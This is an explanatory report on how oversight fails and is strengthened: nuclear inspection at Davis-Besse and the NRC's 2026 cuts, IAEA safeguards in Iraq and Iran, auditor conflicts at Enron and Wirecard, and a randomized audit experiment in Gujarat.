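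Honest records in spring 2000 could have alerted the regulator almost two years earlier, but only if the person reading them understood what the deposits meant. The resident inspector said that photographs of rust on the lid would not have worried him. Nothing in the company's admissions suggests that FirstEnergy's staff knew about the cavity, so they could not have disclosed it. They blamed the deposits on leaking joints higher up, as they had for years.

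Finding the corrosion early therefore required someone who knew that rust in the air filters meant steel was corroding somewhere, and who insisted on seeing the whole lid. Most of the later reforms addressed this lack of knowledge. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* lists better training for inspectors, stricter examinations of lids and a new system for learning from problems at other plants. It also lists closer attention to whether a plant's managers put safety first, which the agency had told GAO in 2004 was too subjective to inspect routinely.

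Even an expert would have needed the inspection videotapes, which FirstEnergy had kept, to expose the false account of the 1996 inspection. The 1996 tape showed that the camera could not reach the whole lid. A consultant who reviewed the tapes from 2000 found deposits so thick that in places they filled the gap between the lid and the insulation above it. He described them in a report that Geisen read in autumn 2001, while FirstEnergy was still trying to persuade the NRC to let the reactor run.

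## Inspectors on site: resident nuclear inspectors and the IAEA

Regulators station inspectors on site because some evidence never gets into a report. The NRC had two inspectors working at FirstEnergy's plant while the company was describing its reactor lid to the agency by letter.

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC drew up a list of inspection tasks, several of which inspectors could only do on site. They had to look for jumpers, temporary wires that bypass part of a circuit, and check whether workers had removed the ones recorded as removed. They also had to watch routine maintenance for mistakes, such as using the wrong lubricant, that would never appear in the paperwork if the worker didn't notice them. At Davis-Besse, anyone who had looked closely at the lid after the 2000 cleaning would have seen that the signed work order was wrong.

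Surprise matters because people behave differently when they expect a visitor. Under 10 CFR 50.70, a licensee must give resident inspectors the same immediate access as its regular employees, once the inspectors have met the security and radiation rules. Its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The licensee must also provide the inspectors with an office.

Inspectors also talk to people who work at the site. An electrician who would never file a complaint may answer a question in a corridor, and the answer reaches the regulator without passing through the managers who approve the company's letters.

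### The resident inspectors

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began posting inspectors at plants as a trial in 1974. The NRC made the practice permanent in 1977, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, and sent out twenty inspectors the following year. The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania then sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector.

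Every U.S. nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In an ordinary week, according to the NRC, they visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, walk through parts of the plant and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. They also read the plant's own reports of problems and check whether it has fixed them. They do some of this work at night or on weekends. When something goes wrong, they give the agency its first assessment. Employees can also bring allegations directly to them.

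Inspectors who spend years at one plant may come to see things as its staff do. The NRC therefore moves them after seven years at most, requires them to disclose earlier relationships with the plant's employees or contractors, and discourages them from joining social activities that include plant employees. Inspectors usually live nearby, so avoiding these activities is probably hard in a small town. The seven-year limit is a compromise, because an inspector needs time to learn what is normal for a particular plant.

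Even two full-time inspectors see only a sample of a plant's work. Before 2026, the NRC's baseline programme, the minimum that every plant receives whatever its record, took about 2,018 hours a year at a typical site, including visits by specialists from regional offices. That is roughly what one full-time employee works in a year, at a plant that employs hundreds of people. The inspection procedures specify how many examples to check. For fire protection, the NRC lowered the range from 16–24 to 12–20 in 2026.

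### The cuts of March 2026

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved an overhaul that the agency says will cut baseline inspection by 38%, to about 1,245 hours a year. Congress had told the agency in 2024 to make its oversight more efficient, and President Trump told it by executive order in 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens. Each plant will keep its two resident inspectors, who will take over some work from regional specialists. Inspectors will work remotely when documents and interviews are enough, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

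NRC staff argued in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that plants have become safer while inspection hours have barely changed. Since 2020 reactors have had about half as many emergency shutdowns a year as they did between 2000 and 2004. Events that raised the risk of core damage have fallen by about 60% since 2000. A plant can hardly hide an emergency shutdown, and the count doesn't depend on how hard inspectors look, but such counts are poor measures of slow damage. The reactor lid at Davis-Besse corroded for years without adding to them.

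The staff also cut or merged procedures that had revealed few problems. Citing a survey and the industry's performance, they reduced the hours for checking for boric acid corrosion, which had eaten through the lid. They dropped the procedure for verifying the performance figures that plants report about themselves and moved its main elements into other inspections. Inspectors had found very few violations with it and thought it took more time than it was worth. But regular checking may be one reason the figures were accurate.

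The evidence was stronger for one cut, to the team visits made every two years to review how plants find and fix their own problems. The procedure for these reviews had produced 972 findings in ten years, more than any other procedure. Only 12 ranked above the lowest level of safety significance, and none of those came from the team visits. Inspectors had made all 12 during daily work or while following up particular issues.

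The commissioners nevertheless kept that team inspection, in a smaller form and every three years. One of them, Matthew Marzano, had argued that only a dedicated team assesses a plant's whole system for correcting problems and notices when its attitude to safety is slipping. In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026), he approved most of the plan but warned that the changes add up to "greater reliance on licensees" to find their own faults. He also worried about overloading the residents, and the commissioners ordered that the residents be trained for their new duties. Training matters because the inspector who saw photographs of rust at Davis-Besse did not know what it meant.

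The commissioners cut engineering inspections further than their staff had proposed. The staff wanted a 175-hour inspection every year to look for hidden design and maintenance faults, but the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) of 25 March requires one only every three years. The 38% figure comes from the staff's version, so the final cut may be larger. Marzano wanted to keep the yearly inspection. He pointed out that these inspections look for equipment that is close to failing, so most of their findings seem minor, and that their value appears only when an accident makes the equipment necessary.

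*Trump has undermined the agency*, a CNN report by Nilsen from before the vote, quotes Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, as saying that the inspections facing cuts "don't yield a lot of safety benefit" because plants now manage those areas well. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had made "significant safety findings" that the plants had missed, but did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, cited the self-inspections that overlooked safety problems at Fukushima before the 2011 meltdown. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, did not think reductions were bad in themselves, but said the agency had to check afterwards whether it had done the right thing.

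The NRC plans to review the results by December 2028, but another of the changes will make that harder. Until now inspectors have published some problems that could have become serious. Under the new rule they will generally publish only those that had an actual effect, such as a safety system that would not have worked, though plants must still correct the rest. The number of published findings will therefore fall even if the plants don't improve, and outsiders will have less information. The staff's list of drawbacks includes less public confidence, missed hidden faults and delays in spotting early signs of decline. The official who signed the paper for the NRC's Midwest region, which includes Davis-Besse, recorded that he did not concur. The paper mentions one formal objection, to the new reporting rule, but the agency has not published it.

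### Mock attacks on power plants

Since 1991 the NRC has tested plants' guards with mock attacks. After September 2001 it began holding these exercises every three years, and Congress later required that schedule by law. The law also requires the agency to reduce any conflict of interest that could affect the results.

In early April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that, after the current three-year round ends in 2028, the agency will watch a single drill that the company runs itself. The NRC will also stop supplying the mock attackers and their laser equipment, so a company may end up providing both the attackers and the defenders. Groom said in *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) that the scenarios will be more realistic because licensees know their buildings better than the agency does. The NRC will still choose the target, but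 it will no longer label drills "effective" or "ineffective", since Groom thinks the labels made both sides care more about winning than learning. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) estimates a saving of about half the resources used across all security inspections.

Edwin Lyman, a physicist who follows nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the future drills a "stage-managed event" in the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). He argues that a drill run by the plant's managers creates the conflict of interest that Congress told the NRC to reduce. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC's own staff had instead proposed two NRC-led drills per visit, because a single drill may end quickly or test only one way into the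 plant.

Groom's point about local knowledge is a good reason to let companies help plan the drills, as the staff had also proposed, but it doesn't explain why companies should run them. A company that designs the attack on its own plant has a reason to avoid testing the weakness it worries about most, and an observer who sees only the drill may never learn which attacks were left out.

### The IAEA before and after Iraq

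The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspects sovereign states, which can refuse to let its inspectors in. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors verify that none has gone missing. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take measurements, seal containers and install cameras to monitor it between visits.

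Until 1991 the agency in practice checked little beyond what states declared. Iraq had signed the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared material in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. They discovered a secret weapons programme that employed thousands of people and was trying to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine reason to enter. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

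During earlier visits, the inspectors had verified Iraq's declarations, which were broadly correct about the material they covered. But the declarations were incomplete, and nothing in the inspection routine would have revealed that.

### Searching for what nobody declared

The IAEA's main answer was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997 and that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that does so must report much more, including its uranium mines, factories that make parts for centrifuges (the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.

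Inspectors also began wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. Enriching uranium releases tiny particles that settle on walls and equipment, and a laboratory can measure how enriched a single particle is. The method is effective because the particles are hard to remove. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples there, but the inspectors still found enriched uranium.

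Finding a particle of enriched uranium doesn't show inspectors how it got there. Iran said that traces of highly enriched uranium had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. Inspectors could test this only after Pakistan, the source of the parts, supplied some for comparison in 2005, and the results largely supported Iran's account. In January 2023, on an unannounced visit to Iran's underground plant at Fordow, inspectors noticed that the centrifuges were connected differently from what Iran had declared. Samples then revealed particles enriched to 83.7%, close to weapons grade, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60%. Iran blamed an accidental fluctuation, and the IAEA later accepted that the evidence was consistent with that explanation. The inspectors could recognise the change in the connections only because they had Iran's declared design for comparison.

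The agency also buys commercial satellite images, which can show new construction or an unexpected fence, and compares them with trade data and information from other governments. It uses all this to assess each country every year. Where the Additional Protocol is in force and the evaluation finds nothing suspicious, the IAEA can conclude that all the country's nuclear material, declared or not, is in peaceful use. It has done so for more than 70 countries. For other states it usually vouches only for the material they declared. Even the broader conclusion is a judgement that the agency's information is consistent, since no inspection can prove that a country has no secret workshop.

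### Iran since June 2025

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes its centrifuges. Since then, the agency has not known how many centrifuges Iran has. But inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, and they kept a close count of the uranium.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th, but that morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing on the 22nd. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

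The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on the day the bombing started. By the agency's usual measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg themselves. They aim to check such material every month, because a state could turn it into a weapon quickly. By February they had not seen it for more than eight months, and the agency could no longer say how much there was or where it was.

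A count of nuclear material stays useful only while seals, cameras or repeat visits can show that nobody has moved anything since. If that evidence is interrupted, the IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", and inspectors have to count again.

By February 2026 Iran had let IAEA inspectors into every nuclear facility that the earlier attacks had spared, except one under construction that held no nuclear material. Inspections stopped again after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records a visit to the Bushehr power plant in early June and no other visits since the new attacks. In September the European Union complained that inspectors had visited no facilities in the latest reporting period. By November they had returned to Bushehr but had gone nowhere else.

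Satellite images have partly made up for the IAEA's lack of access. Early in 2026 they showed vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. The vehicles could have been removing the uranium, repairing the tunnels or clearing rubble. The IAEA wrote that, without access, it could not confirm the purpose of similar activity at the bombed enrichment plants.

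The new enrichment plant is the clearest example of what the agency has lost. Iran said in February that the attacks had hit the plant, but did not say whether it held nuclear material. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency admitted in a confidential report on 13 November that it still did not know the plant's exact location. Diplomats believe it is inside the Isfahan tunnels. Inspectors know the plant exists only because Iran told them about it, one day before they could have inspected it.

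The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, but promised to resume its obligations once conditions allowed. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot make those obligations conditional on the end of perceived threats. Iran's fear is understandable, since its attackers have already returned once. But besides withholding access, Iran has not submitted the written report on the bombed sites and their uranium that its agreement requires.

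*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes the United States, Britain, France and Germany telling the IAEA's board on 19 November that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Returning would not restore the knowledge inspectors had in June 2025. If they found less than 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, the rest might be under rubble or at a site Iran had never declared, and they would need Iran's account to know where to start looking.

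## Auditors chosen and paid by the audited: Enron, Wirecard and an experiment in Gujarat

A listed company chooses and pays the accounting firm that audits it, and can hire a different firm the next year. Shareholders usually vote on the choice but rarely reject the firm the company proposes. A nuclear plant's owner also pays fees that help fund the NRC's inspections, but it cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

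### What an audit certifies

A company's managers write its accounts, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. A clean ("unqualified") opinion means that the auditor has reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it could influence an investor's decision. Reasonable assurance is a high standard but falls short of certainty, because auditors test only samples of transactions. The opinion is not a guarantee that the company is well run or will survive.

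Much of an auditor's skill lies in knowing how far to trust different kinds of evidence. Suppose a company reports €10 million in a bank account. The weakest evidence is the finance director's word, even in a signed letter. The company's own ledger is somewhat better, if the company controls who can change it. A bank statement comes from an outsider, but somebody at the company may have altered it before handing it over, and a scan is easier to alter than an original. *External confirmation*, evidence the auditor gets directly from a third party, is stronger. The auditor writes to the bank at an address found independently, and the bank replies to the auditor.

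External confirmation works better against invented assets than against hidden debts. If a company invents a €10 million bank balance, the bank's reply will expose it, but if the company owes €10 million to a lender it never mentioned, the auditor doesn't know whom to ask. Enron mostly hid debts and losses, while Wirecard mostly invented sales and cash, which should have been easier to catch.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

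In December 2001 Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships that looked independent. US accounting rules allowed this if an outsider controlled the partnership and had supplied at least 3% of the partnership's capital at its own risk.

In 1997 Enron used one such entity, Chewco, to buy a partner's $383 million stake in a joint investment. The outsiders therefore had to risk about $11.5 million of their own. They borrowed nearly all of it from Barclays, which required a $6.6 million cash reserve, and that money came from the joint investment. The outside stake was therefore well under 3%, and Chewco's debts belonged in Enron's accounts from the start. Enron admitted this in November 2001. Its corrections for Chewco and related entities added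 $628 million to its reported debt for 2000 and removed nearly $600 million from the profits it had reported since 1997.

Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress in December 2001 that Enron had withheld the agreement about the reserve. If so, Andersen was misled about Chewco by incomplete information, much as the NRC was at Davis-Besse.

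Andersen knew far more about the partnerships that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran. Fastow made at least $30 million from them while they did business with his employer. One partnership helped to set up four entities called the Raptors, which promised to compensate Enron if certain investments lost value. The Raptors' main means of paying was Enron's own shares, so the protection failed when those shares and the investments fell together. A committee of Enron's board led by William Powers, a law school dean, reported in February 2002 that the Raptors had inflated Enron's profits by almost $1 billion in little more than a year. It also found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the Fastow partnerships, on top of its normal audit fees.

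On 5 February 2001, fourteen Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email one of them wrote the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and Enron's heavy reliance on transactions with his partnerships. They also noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep the client. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, had objected to the treatment of the Raptors. Enron complained about him, and in March Andersen removed him from Enron work. By the time Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, warned the company's chairman in August, Andersen had been arguing about the Raptors internally for months.

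In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. The federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook had reasoned in 1990 that it would be irrational for an accounting firm to join a client's fraud, because the fee for one audit is tiny compared with the value of the firm's reputation. Enron did account for well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. But David Duncan, the partner in charge of the account, had few other clients and his standing in the firm depended on Enron, so he had reason to be lenient even if the firm had reason to be strict.

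Andersen's end shows that Easterbrook was right about the value of a reputation, but fear of losing it was not enough to make the Houston partners refuse to approve Enron's accounts. In October 2001, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, began asking about Enron, Duncan's team shredded large quantities of documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had not told jurors that they had to find conscious wrongdoing, but by then the firm had almost no staff left.

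### The reforms of 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 ended the auditing profession's self-regulation by creating the PCAOB, which writes standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. The act banned auditors from selling their audit clients most kinds of consulting, such as designing their accounting systems, and required the lead partner on each audit to change at least every five years. Chief executives and finance chiefs now have to certify their companies' accounts personally, and misleading an auditor is an offence.

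The act also moved the power to hire, pay and dismiss the auditor from the managers to a committee of independent directors. This was its most direct answer to the conflict of interest, because managers could no longer easily get rid of an awkward auditor. However, the committee's members sit on the same board as the chief executive, and the company still pays the auditor. In 2011 the PCAOB considered making companies change audit firms every few years. Companies objected that a new firm takes years to understand a complicated business, the House of Representatives voted to forbid the rule, and the PCAOB dropped the idea.

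### Wirecard's money in escrow

In 2018 Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, joined the DAX, the index of Germany's thirty leading listed companies. It said that where it lacked a licence, partner companies processed card payments for the merchants it referred to them. The three main partners were in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Wirecard recorded the merchants' full fees as its revenue and the partners' commissions as a cost.

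Most of the resulting money supposedly went into escrow accounts managed by an outside trustee, not into Wirecard's own bank accounts. Wirecard said the money was security for its agreement to cover the partners' losses, for instance when a merchant had to refund its customers. The accounting firm KPMG, which later investigated, noted that the escrow balances grew roughly in step with the revenue from the partners. Invented sales were therefore recorded as cash in escrow, which seemed to prove that the sales were real.

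The trustee also stood between the auditor and the bank. EY, another of the big accounting firms, had audited Wirecard since 2009. In 2016 it asked the trustee, a Singapore firm called Citadelle, to confirm what it held, and the first answer did not support Wirecard's figure. According to the Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), Wirecard's head of accounting told EY that the reply covered only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. The same day, Citadelle sent Wirecard an email confirming €150 million. A finance employee later told prosecutors that they did not know what "direct cash" meant.

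Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai and has confessed, told the court in Munich that in later years he made fake bank statements and balance confirmations in Citadelle's name. He is a defendant hoping for a lighter sentence, so he has a reason to help the prosecution, but he was also describing his own crimes.

EY could have bypassed the trustee by writing to OCBC Bank in Singapore, which supposedly held the money. According to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, people with first-hand knowledge said EY did not check with the bank between 2016 and 2018. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. A senior auditor at another firm told the newspaper that getting independent confirmation of bank balances was "equivalent to day-one training at audit school".

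On 16 and 29 March 2017, EY warned Wirecard in writing that it had too little proof of revenue from 2015 and 2016, and threatened to qualify its opinion, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. On 5 April it gave a clean opinion anyway. Martin Wambach, an auditor whom the German parliament appointed to examine EY's work, went through its working papers and 40,000 emails. He found that EY had missed signs of fraud in its 2014 to 2016 audits and had accepted executives' verbal assurances on key questions, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. In the 2018 audit, EY had apparently verified the partners' revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee.

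Those confirmations were only nominally external, because Wirecard had chosen the partners and the trustee, and the prosecution says the partner business was a sham. A letter from a third party is valuable because the third party has no reason to lie, and EY had too little evidence that this was true of the partners or the trustee.

### The regulator turns on the critics

Investors who had bet against Wirecard accused it of fraud from 2008. The *Financial Times* questioned its accounts from 2015. In January 2019 the newspaper reported that staff at Wirecard's Singapore office were suspected of forging contracts, drawing on documents from Pav Gill, a lawyer there. In April it reported that three partners had supplied half of Wirecard's revenue and almost all of its profit.

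BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, acted first against the people making these accusations. For two months from February 2019, it banned new bets on a fall in Wirecard's share price, its first such ban for a single company. It based the ban partly on a claim by Wirecard's lawyer, passed on by Munich prosecutors, that journalists were trying to extort money from the company. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two *Financial Times* reporters, alleging market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the reporters in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

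Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so BaFin had some reason to suspect them. It could have investigated both the short sellers and Wirecard, but it left Wirecard's accounts to a small private panel, which had no power to force the company to cooperate and had not finished when the company failed. In a 2020 review, ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, found among other faults that BaFin's managers had too little information about their employees' shareholdings to control conflicts of interest. Some of those employees had been trading Wirecard shares.

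### What KPMG could not verify

In October 2019, after more articles in the *Financial Times*, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG for a special investigation that was supposed to settle the matter. In its *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), dated 27 April, KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the partners' revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed.

KPMG traced €85 million that the partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. For about €1 billion that had supposedly gone into escrow, it saw only the trustee's confirmations of the balances, not bank statements. The trustee had ended its contract with Wirecard in late 2019 and no longer answered questions. A law firm took over as trustee, and KPMG received no evidence that anyone at Wirecard had checked whether either trustee was reliable. The board's resolution appointing the law firm was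 dated about three months after it had taken over.

Wirecard took months to hand over some documents and never produced others. Almost all the documents it did supply were electronic copies, which KPMG could not authenticate. KPMG also asked the management board for a final signed statement about the information the board had provided. Such statements are the lowest grade of audit evidence, but KPMG never got one. Wirecard said that it had kept no formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017, but four days before KPMG finished, EY gave KPMG minutes of those meetings.

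Yet many of the documents agreed with each other. KPMG could at least partly check the partners' statements against their contracts for about 75% of the revenue, and found discrepancies of only €5 million. Wirecard also supplied more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. KPMG had not finished analysing them, but had found no material difference from the accounts and no serious reason to doubt the data. In September 2026 the judge trying Wirecard's managers said that the court had found no indication that the partner business had existed. Records from one source can be consistent even when they are false, because the same people may have produced them all.

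Wirecard presented the inconclusive result as an acquittal. In *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), it told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. A few days later it went further in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), stating that the partner revenues had been verified to the standard of an ordinary annual audit and listing the partners' and trustees' confirmations among the documents. KPMG had said that such documents were not enough for its purposes. EY also tried to soften the report. It wrote to Wirecard's board that publishing KPMG's findings alone could mislead readers and that the partner business needed to be shown in its overall context, according to City A.M.'s *EY told Wirecard that KPMG audit ‘risked misinterpretation’*.

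### The banks answer

By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. In March 2020 EY received confirmations from both, but KPMG would not vouch for them. KPMG wanted direct replies from the neutral office at each bank that handles such inquiries, and the pandemic had delayed those replies.

In June the banks, which The Edge Singapore names as the Bank of the Philippine Islands and BDO Unibank, told EY that the account statements it had seen were spurious. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet and almost equal to its shareholders' equity at the end of 2018. The Philippine central bank said that none of the money had entered the country's financial system. On 22 June Wirecard's board conceded that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and three days later the company filed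 for insolvency. OCBC said that neither Wirecard nor its Singapore trustee had ever had an escrow account with the bank.

The banks' replies settled within days a question that years of audits and a six-month investigation had not, because the banks could tell whether the money was there. But asking a bank does not guarantee a reliable answer, since the March confirmations had also carried the banks' names. EY needed an answer from bank staff whom nobody connected with Wirecard had chosen.

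### EY's defence and the courts

According to Fortune (2020), EY said that Wirecard's employees had carried out "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud" with parties in several countries, and that even the most robust audit might not uncover such a scheme. This is a fairly strong defence of EY's 2019 audit, since somebody had prepared false confirmations in the name of real banks and EY did refuse to sign. The defence is much weaker for 2016 to 2018, when EY could have asked OCBC directly. Even if the bank had declined to discuss a trustee's account, the trustee's refusal to allow the question would have been informative.

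In 2023 APAS, the German regulator of auditors, fined EY €500,000 over its work for Wirecard and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed ones. The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) reports that APAS also fined five current and former employees, and that it made no formal finding on whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently.

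Civil claims for much larger sums are moving slowly. Wirecard's insolvency administrator wants €1.5 billion from EY. In December 2025 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ordered EY to let him see its files on the 2016 to 2019 audits, including internal working papers that a lower court had allowed it to withhold. His claim to the files for 2014 and 2015 came too late.

A Bavarian court ruled in February 2025 that shareholders could not sue EY together in a single test case, because such cases cover only false information given to the market, and Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts. Antenne Bayern's *Wirecard-Skandal* reported in October 2026 that the Federal Court of Justice had rejected the appeals. Shareholders can still sue EY for breaching its duties as an auditor, and their lawyers welcomed the ruling because it lets suspended civil suits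 resume (Antenne Bayern, 2026). That spring, the court had already held that a lender's suit against EY should not have waited for the test case, according to the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026). Shareholders have little chance of recovering money from Wirecard itself, because the court has also ranked their claims behind those of ordinary creditors, as Reiter and Kleinmann explain in *No money for Wirecard shareholders from insolvency estate* (2026).

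Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 with Bellenhaus and the former head of accounting. The prosecution puts the damage at €3 billion. Braun and the former head of accounting deny involvement. Braun says the partner business was real and that Jan Marsalek, a fellow board member who fled in 2020, diverted its profits without his knowledge. In September 2026 the presiding judge called this theory speculation, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. The court plans to deliver its verdict on 14 January 2027, though Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard* reports that the date could be pushed back again.

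In 2021 Germany gave BaFin the power to examine listed companies' accounts itself, required companies to change audit firms after ten years, and greatly raised the limits on auditors' liability for mistakes, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

### The new US standard on confirmation

The PCAOB replaced its standard on confirmations in September 2023. Inspectors kept finding problems in this area. Some auditors had lost control of the process by letting the client handle the requests or replies, which the Federal Register (2023) notice cites as one reason for the change. The new standard, *AS 2310*, applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

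Auditors must now confirm cash that third parties hold, or get equally good evidence by looking directly at the records of a knowledgeable outside source, for example by viewing the account on the bank's own system. The old standard focused on money that customers owed. The auditor, not the client, must choose which items to confirm, send the requests and receive the answers. If cash poses a significant risk and the auditor has neither confirmed it nor looked directly at outside records, the auditor must tell the audit committee, as the accountants DiDio, Peña and colleagues explain.

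The standard also limits "negative" confirmation requests, which ask the recipient to reply only if the figure is wrong. A recipient who doesn't reply may have agreed with the figure or simply thrown the letter away. Auditors may use such requests only alongside other tests.

Applied to Wirecard, these rules would have barred EY from relying on screenshots from the client, but would not necessarily have required it to contact OCBC. The trustee was a third party that claimed to hold the cash, so an auditor could have written to it, received its reply directly, and still have been deceived. The auditor has to judge whether the confirming party is knowledgeable and unbiased, and a standard cannot ensure that this judgement is sound. Wirecard's audits also fell outside the PCAOB's rules, and IAS Plus' *PCAOB AS 2310* noted at the time that the international standards had not changed.

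### The experiment in Gujarat

Enron and Wirecard are known because their audits failed. Thousands of other companies choose and pay their auditors yet publish honest accounts, so the two scandals cannot show how much the arrangement contributes to false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured this effect in a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

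Since 1996 a court order had required Gujarat's more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and reported to the state's pollution regulator, which could fine the owner or cut off the factory's water and electricity. The factory chose the auditor and negotiated the fee.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. At random, they put 240 in a control group that kept the existing system and 233 in a treatment group with new rules:

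- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factory could neither reward nor punish them.
- Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, usually within days. The study calls these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

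Auditors in the control group, who worked under the existing system, reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. Independent back-checks found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the independent readings. An auditor who wrote down a figure just under the limit protected the client without claiming an implausibly clean factory.

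Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully at the treatment factories. Their reporting depended on who had hired them and whether anybody might check, so the reform did not work simply by bringing in more honest people.

The treatment factories responded too, and by the researchers' final survey, about six months after the second year of audits, their pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group. This is a modest average change compared with how widely factories differ from one another. The biggest polluters accounted for most of the drop. They had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

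Random assignment makes these results much stronger evidence than any scandal. The two groups of factories faced the same law and the same regulator, and differed only by chance before the experiment began, so the new rules, rather than some peculiarity of the companies, caused the more truthful reports. The researchers could also learn the true figures without waiting for a fraud to collapse, which let them count false reports that would never have caused a scandal.

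The experiment does not show which of the new rules improved the audits. Factories may have lost influence over auditors because they no longer chose them, or because they no longer paid them. Auditors' fear of the back-checks may have mattered most. The fixed fee was also higher than many factories had been paying, which may have let auditors afford to take real measurements. Accuracy pay began only in the second year, so comparing the two years gives some indication of its effect, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were real.

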